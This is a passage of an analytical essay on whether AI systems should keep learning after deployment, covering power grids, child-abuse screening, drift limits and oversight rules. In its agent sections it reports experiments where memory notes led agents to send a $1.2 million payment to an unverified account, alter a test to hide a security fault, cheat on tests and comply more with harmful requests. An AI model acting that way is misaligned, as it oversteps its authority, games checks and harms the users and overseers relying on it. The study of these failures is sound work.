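In a power grid the worst harm is a blackout, which can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, and restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Nobody has blamed a learning system. The official inquiry, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), found that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Even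 truthful feedback is of little use when the whole failure takes only 90 seconds.

A guarantee is also hard to obtain. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a fixed safety layer that simulates each action before it takes effect and blocks the dangerous ones. The design is sound, and it worked in simulation on a large grid that the controller had not been trained on. But such a layer can block only the dangers that its simulator reproduces, and a fast simulator is likely to miss a blackout with many interacting causes. For now, direct control of a grid should be off limits to a system that keeps learning.

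Advising grid operators is a milder case. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support decisions in a grid control room. It leaves people in full control. A system that keeps learning could do this job if the operators had the time and information to reject a bad suggestion. If they have only seconds, they will tend to accept whatever it suggests.

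### Screening reports of child abuse

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Staff have minutes to decide which reports to investigate. An abused child they miss may be injured or killed, while a needless investigation frightens a family and may put a child in foster care. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive software for this work, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

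The best evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. For some families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, without simply following the score. This was apparently because the score summarised a family's history and left more time to discuss the new allegation.

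Developers had trained the model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, and the trial ran from late 2020 to early 2022. The model was evidently still useful despite its old data, and the result did not depend on learning during deployment.

A learner would get very poor feedback here. Outcomes take up to two years to appear, and at the trial's pace the county would decide on about 4,000 more families in that time. The outcome data also have the selective labels problem, as a lender's records do. The county investigated only about 30% of reports, and many of the other families never heard from the agency, so a missed case of abuse can look like a correct decision to stay away. A high score can also prompt an investigation that leads to a removal, which then seems to confirm the score.

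Other records are no more reliable. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) mentions tools that predict whether someone will report the family again, which depends on neighbours and teachers as well as on the parents. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) compared scores from a risk assessment adopted in more than 30 states with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in, and found that the two often didn't match.

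Grimon and Mills avoided much of this by using hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. But even with thousands of children and 17 months of data, the effect on their combined measure of harm was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). An operator checking the same records for signs that the system had learned something harmful would need about as long to notice a change as large as the tool's entire benefit.

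No guarantee is available either. A fixed rule can require an investigation whenever a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, as the law in that state does, but most reports are less clear. Forbidding the system to cancel investigations wouldn't work, because the agency has too few investigators and investigations also do harm. The task is off limits to a system that keeps learning, but a model that doesn't learn in deployment may save children from injury by giving staff a score they are free to ignore.

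### The results together

| Task | Worst harm before correction | Feedback | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking music or products | Wasted time or money | Fast, fairly truthful | Not needed | Learning allowed |
| Ranking open video feeds for vulnerable users | Lasting injury | Fast but misleading | Only a fully checked collection | Off limits without one |
| Trading: predicting prices | Loss of the firm's money | Fast and truthful | Order limits and a stop on losses | Learning allowed within them |
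| Trading: placing and cancelling orders | Distorted prices | Rewards manipulation | None | Reviewed updates only |
| Cooling a data centre | Hours of lost service | Fast, mostly truthful | Fixed limits and a fallback | Learning allowed |
| Controlling a power grid | Deaths in a blackout | Too late to help | Only as good as the simulator | Off limits |
| Screening reports of child abuse | Death or injury of a child | Up to two years, misleading | None | Off limits |
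| Insulin dosing | Fatal low blood sugar | Fast, mostly truthful | Fixed learning rule, but no proven safe dose limit | Off limits without such a limit |
| Robot arm choosing its movements | Crushing injury | Fast, but too late | Separate limits on force and distance | Learning allowed within them |
| Flight control | Crash | Fast, but too late | Only if a fixed controller can always recover | Off limits without one |
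| Weapon targeting | Killing civilians | Often missing | None | Off limits |

Insulin dosing fails the test even though the FDA has already cleared the iLet, so either the FDA was too lenient or the test is too strict.

### Surgeons learn on living patients

A wrong cut can be permanent, so the test, applied literally, would put surgery off limits to trainee surgeons. Hospitals solve this by supervising them. A trainee first watches, then does simple steps with a senior surgeon at the table, later operates with one nearby, and eventually works alone.

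If a competent person checks each of a learning system's actions before it takes effect, and has the time and knowledge to reject it, a bad action can be withdrawn and the harm should be reversible. There is some evidence that people do catch a system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes displayed wrong risk scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

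The later stages of surgical training don't carry over to AI systems as well. Supervisors step back because a trainee's record is a good guide to what the trainee will do next. Learning a new stitch doesn't make a surgeon forget how to stop a bleed, but a neural network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one. An AI system should therefore learn only while someone checks its every action, and then work alone as a fixed version that has passed its tests.

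Qualified surgeons, however, keep learning for decades without anyone checking each cut. Hospitals accept this partly because they can't stop a surgeon from learning, and partly because a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. The second reason also applies to an AI system that learns separately for each user, such as an insulin pump that adapts to its wearer, but not to one that applies what it learns to all its users.

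### When freezing costs more lives

Suppose a hospital's frozen alarm misses 20 dying patients a year. An alarm that keeps learning would miss 12, but each year there is a 5% chance that it learns something that kills 100 more patients before anyone notices. That makes 12 + 0.05 × 100 = 17 expected deaths a year, three fewer than with the frozen alarm, but the learning alarm would still be off limits under the test.

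The case for the learner depends on that 5%. If the real figure is above 8%, the learner kills more people than the frozen alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 8% would require about 36 years of use without a disastrous lesson. A single shared learner would need all 36 years, but 36 hospitals with separate learners could do it in one year if their failures are independent and their learning rule stays the same.

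The learner also has to outperform reviewed updates. If monthly reviewed updates reduced the number of missed patients to 14, they would save more lives than the learner.

These figures suggest an exception to the test. A learner could be allowed to do a task that risks irreversible harm, even without a guarantee, if a trial of many separate copies showed that its learning rule did less harm than a frozen system with regular reviewed updates. The iLet's trial came close, but it would have had to be larger and include a version whose doses a doctor reviewed. A power grid can't be tested this way because a country has only one.

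### Who sets the thresholds, and who agreed to them?

Several terms in the test require judgments that no measurement can settle. Somebody has to decide how likely a harm must be to count as plausible, what repair costs are acceptable, and how many wrong decisions are tolerable.

Child abuse screening shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose an agency considers one missed case of abuse as bad as *w* needless investigations. It should then investigate whenever the probability of abuse is above

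1 / (1 + *w*)

If missing an abused child counts as 10 times worse than investigating a family needlessly (*w* = 10), the threshold for investigating is about 9%. If it counts as 4 times worse, the threshold is 20%. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal. If that were also the chance of abuse, an agency using the first value would investigate and an agency using the second would not, even though they accepted the same prediction. A learner that adjusts its own threshold therefore changes how the two errors are weighed without anyone having decided that it should. The threshold should stay fixed even if the system is allowed to learn everything else.

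The people affected might reasonably want a say in the choice. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for asking them what they consider fair, and notes that Allegheny County commissioned an ethical analysis before it introduced its tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. Such consultation can't make people agree, but it at least lets people other than the software's developers consider the choice.

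Consent varies just as much. Someone who wears an insulin pump has chosen it, gets the benefit and can take it off. A family reported to child protective services hasn't chosen to be scored and may not know that a score exists. About 37% of American children go through a child welfare investigation before they are 18, according to research that Grimon and Mills cite. Consent can reasonably justify more risk to the person who gives it, but it can't justify risk to others, such as pedestrians, patients in other hospitals or children. Tasks without consent also tend to have worse feedback, because fewer of the people affected know enough to complain.

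### Should someone have to be answerable?

Some philosophers would add a fourth criterion, that somebody must be answerable for what the system does. The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. If an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and calls this the responsibility gap.

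In one of the paper's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. In another, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias also points out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they are part of how it works rather than a defect. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow, who made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, concluded instead that using them would be wrong.

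The most obvious reply is that somebody chose to switch the learning on. The maker of the robot pet couldn't foresee that it would gallop, but could foresee that a robot free to change its gait might hurt a child, and could have limited its speed. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the product without a proper warning. A manufacturer can be careless in this way without being able to predict the particular accident.

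Another reply is that responsibility comes in several kinds. Blame may require control, but duties to pay for the damage, explain what happened and prevent it from happening again don't. Trading regulators take this view. ESMA writes that regulatory accountability "cannot be transferred", even if a firm bought its algorithm, and AFM holds firms fully accountable for self-learning models. This settles who pays, but it still leaves the victim with no one who knew what the system was going to do. When someone has died, many people will feel that something is still missing.

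Answerability would work badly as a fourth criterion for sorting tasks. If it means blame, it rules out even the learning lift, which at worst makes someone miss a meeting. If it means legal liability, a legislature can satisfy it for any task, including weapon targeting, by passing a law. It works better as a condition on everyone who runs a learning system, whatever the task. A named organisation must have decided to switch learning on, be able to switch it off, and pay for any harm the system causes.

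The duty to explain does add a requirement for decisions that people are entitled to challenge, such as refusing a benefit or removing a child from a family. A court that reviews the decision a year later needs the version of the system that made it. AFM asks trading firms to record model versions, retraining and human interventions, and an agency that decides about families should record at least as much. A system that changes after every case shouldn't make such decisions if its operator can't restore the version that decided a given case, even where the harm is reversible and the feedback is good.

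## Does the test work for general-purpose assistants and agents?

The combined test sorts tasks, so whoever applies it has to know what people will do with the system. An insulin pump only doses insulin, but a general-purpose assistant may both tidy up meeting notes and pay a supplier, and its maker can't know in advance what users will ask it to do. If the assistant counts as a single task, the strictest restriction applies to everything it does, and it can't learn even that a user prefers short answers. That would rule out the memory features of today's large chatbots.

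The test lets designers split a task into parts that don't affect each other. An assistant could then learn from low-stakes requests and stay frozen for dangerous ones. Recent experiments suggest that this is hard, because what an agent learns from harmless work changes how it handles dangerous work.

### What agents learn from harmless work

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. Later sessions began with that note and a much riskier request, where a quick check would reveal a problem. In one of these sessions, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

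Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of cases without notes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%. These tasks all involved code, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks.

The failure came partly from how the agents wrote their notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, typically because the agent had turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule. But a plain transcript of the chore also raised the unsafe rate, to between 10% and 60%, so an accurate record can mislead an agent too. Liang and colleagues built their scenarios to provoke this failure, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

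Better models may not solve the problem. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and took notes on how they did it. They then faced coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but barely changed that of Fable 5, the strongest model tested. Other notes did affect Fable 5, however. After users had asked for stricter feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

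Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer prompts alone could explain such effects in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. All seven models they tested became more willing to carry out harmful requests after storing experience from harmless web and household tasks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 51%, but it was only 38% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The experience was mostly about how to complete tasks, with little about when to refuse. Adding records of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

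The change can be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a customer service agent through 100 rounds of simulated requests and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The logs support this explanation, though ten queries is a small test.

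Agents can also change how their parts work together. Shao and colleagues used software to optimise a coding system, which produced a harmless-looking design that makes three separate attempts and picks the best. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

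Changes to the weights can do similar damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained small language models on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, one task after another. Llama 3 8B complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before this harmless training and 33.5% on average afterwards. The result ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks, which nobody chooses when a system learns in deployment. Mixing 500 examples of good behaviour into each round brought the average down to about 1%, but the model then refused 10.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 4.8%. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples doesn't reliably preserve safety through further training.

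There is less evidence from real use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a vending business. Over three weeks, people persuaded it to give away items and cut prices to zero, until the business went broke. The paper classes this as drift, but an agent that doesn't learn in deployment might have been just as easy to persuade.

### Undoing a lesson

An operator can delete a single bad note stored outside the model's weights. Partly for this reason, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends storing new information there first and moving only stable patterns into the weights, after testing.

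Something a model has learned in its weights is harder to remove because learning it slightly changed many weights, each of which serves many skills. Subtracting last month's change would also disturb what the model has learned since, because later training built on the changed weights. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself on its own coding problems, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

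Deleting a note helps only if somebody can tell which note is at fault. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agent systems had stored about their users. Of the stored proposals that users had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed facts. Memories that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). An agent may also have already written a tool based on a bad note, and deleting the note does not remove the tool.

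### Testing where learning may lead

Since testing every copy after every step is infeasible, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how copies change as they learn. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long series of simulated sessions, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. The results would show the range of behaviour the system can develop. Evaluators could also use them to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in real use will change.

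The iLet trial tested one learning rule on 219 people in much the same way, but an assistant's possible experiences vary far more than glucose readings do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that two obstacles might prevent their plan from working.

Learning may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If the difference between two copies doubles with every session, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the whole after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions.

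A learner may also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. No number of good runs can rule out a bad attractor, though a single bad run is enough to prove that one exists.

The experiments give some reason to worry. Shao and colleagues' service agent would have shown no problems in a 50-round test. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could try all six orders of their three tasks, but ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

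Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these obstacles are, and suggest designing systems to avoid them. A system could stop gathering experience when forecasts become unreliable, or pause learning when the monitor can no longer track it. In a simple version, a developer that has tested an assistant over 50 sessions would clear its notes after 50. Users would lose some useful habits, and one misleading refund in the fifth session could still do harm.

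### Limits on change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several rules that could apply after release. A *drift limit* would require a new evaluation once a system has moved a set distance from its tested behaviour. To measure that distance, Abbas and colleagues suggest giving two versions the same requests *x* and counting how often the type of outcome *g* differs (answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action):

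*D* = Pr[ *g*(old, *x*) ≠ *g*(new, *x*) ]

Suppose the old version refuses 100 of 1,000 test requests. The new version also refuses 100, but ten of them are different ones. The refusal rate is the same, but *D* is 2%, because 20 of the 1,000 decisions changed, ten in each direction. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that *D* misses some changes. If both versions authorise a payment but the new one sends it to the wrong account, *D* stays at zero.

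A single limit for all requests would also be too loose. If ten of the 1,000 requests ask for help with a serious crime, and the new version helps with all ten, *D* may be only 1%. Dangerous requests need their own limit. As with medical devices, testers should also compare each version with the one they originally approved.

An assistant with a million users may have a million copies to check. If a random sample of 30,000 copies contained no failures, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than one copy in 10,000 has gone wrong. The sample wouldn't identify which users have the faulty copies. Checking every copy would, but Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies raises privacy concerns.

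An *update log* would record what a system learned and when. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which discusses cars that adapt to their drivers, recommends tracing both memory changes and software versions so that people can find the cause if a system gets worse. A log helps after an accident but is a weak way to prevent one. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the breadth of a note didn't consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act, so an inspector who only reads the notes may miss the dangerous ones.

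Another proposal is to keep the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour stable while other parts learn. Nobody knows how to separate these parts in a network's weights. One thing developers could protect is the *refusal direction*, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing requests, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found it a poor guide to safety. One kind of training barely changed the direction in the model Mistral 7B, which still complied with 47% of harmful requests. Another kind changed the direction much more, and compliance fell to 1%.

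When an agent learns through notes, freezing its weights isn't enough to achieve the separation, because the model still reads the notes before it acts. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe this way even though their weights stayed frozen.

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* offers a more useful distinction. It considers learning much riskier when updates are unbounded and inscrutable than when they are bounded and readable. Updates are bounded if they can't make the system arbitrarily different from the version that testers examined.

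| | People can read what it learned | People can't read what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | A fixed menu of tested settings | Weights kept inside a certified region |
| **Unbounded** | Free-form notes | Weights that can change without limit |

The notes that misled the Claude models were readable, but nothing limited their content. It would be safer to let an assistant learn only preferences from a fixed menu. If the menu had ten yes-or-no preferences, such as whether a user wants short answers or metric units, there would be 1,024 possible versions of the assistant, few enough for the maker to test them all before release. The menu would exclude preferences like "Never ask for confirmation". But such an assistant couldn't learn new procedures, which is much of what people want from an agent.

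### Limits on actions instead of tasks

For agents that need to learn procedures, limits could apply to actions. A maker can list most of the ways an agent can affect the world, because each requires a tool or a permission, but it can't list every task the agent may receive. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a support assistant that can draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. The same rule could cover payments, deletions and changes to the agent's own safeguards, such as its permissions or monitoring.

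The check itself must not learn, and it must not read the agent's notes. Otherwise a user's old request to stop asking could switch off the check as well. A fixed rule that rejects unverified accounts would have stopped the $1.2 million payment run whatever the agent had learned. The safety controller that stops a robot arm works the same way.

Such a check has to stop nearly all unsafe actions. In Liang and colleagues' everyday scenarios, notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 79%. A check that stopped 95% of those actions would leave a rate of about 4%, still higher than the agent's rate without memory. To get the rate back to 1%, the check would have to stop almost 99% of them.

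People who have to confirm every action may stop checking carefully. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. On a fatal trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless payments may likewise approve the next one without checking it, so agents should ask for confirmation only when an action is hard to undo.

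Some dangerous actions also look ordinary. In one of Liang and colleagues' cases, a software test had correctly caught a fault that gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes from earlier test repairs changed the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, while agents without notes did so in none of their 15. A filter would detect only a file edit, unless the maker had marked the tests as safeguards.

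Limits on actions don't protect people from bad advice. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, a medical agent whose records showed earlier successes with reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. It needed no tool or permission to do this. An assistant could answer medical questions in a new session without notes, but a classifier would have to recognise those questions, and the classifier would have to be frozen too. The combined test is therefore easier to apply to an agent's actions than to its advice.

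### Rules written for finished products

Much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If models gain abilities after deployment, the computing power used in training becomes a poorer guide to which models are dangerous.

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to the tools and extra computing time that make models more capable after training. They would keep the rules on models and add rules on the systems built around them, the companies that provide them and the delegation of work to agents. Wilf-Townsend warns that rules on companies may weaken too if the important changes happen under users' control. A rule about how developers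 let their models learn would avoid some of this problem, because developers make that choice before release.

Liability is also harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurance. An insurance agent then uses the model for a long time, and it unintentionally learns to discriminate illegally against clients. The insurance agent caused the change but may know least about how to prevent it, while the developer, who probably knows most, no longer controls the model.

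Who should bear the cost would reasonably depend on who left the learning on and who could have tested the result. The software company should probably bear most of it if it sold the product with learning switched on and gave its customers no way to check it. A user who deliberately teaches a model to break the law has a much weaker excuse, but may be hard to find or unable to pay.

### Calling it memory

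A firm could try to avoid a limit on learning by calling the learning something else. If a law followed the Oxford essay and did not count memory as learning, it would exempt every agent whose notes made it unsafe in these experiments. A definition based on behaviour would cover those agents. To apply it, an inspector could repeatedly give the same requests to a fresh copy and a used copy and check whether experience had changed the answers.

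User approval is a harder case. If an app asks its user for permission before saving each new note, a person has approved every change, so the system is no longer a learner in the strict sense. But nobody has tested the change, and the user can't reliably tell from a note's wording how it will affect the agent's behavior. For tasks that are off limits to learners, the rule should require that each change be tested as well as approved.

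A company could also release a new version every two hours, about as often as Cursor updates Tab, and call each one a reviewed update. At 12 versions a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have 40 minutes for each. That is enough time to read a test report, but not to learn how the version affects users. If the harm from a change takes two weeks to appear, the company will have released 168 more versions by then. A regulator could ask how often the reviewer has rejected a version, and whether the tests could have detected that harm.

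Inspectors should also check that switching learning off works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that ChatGPT began to address users by first names they had never given it, which it had inferred from earlier interactions. It did so even with users who had disabled memory and personalisation. If a used copy and a fresh copy still behave differently with learning switched off, the system is carrying over something that the switch doesn't control.
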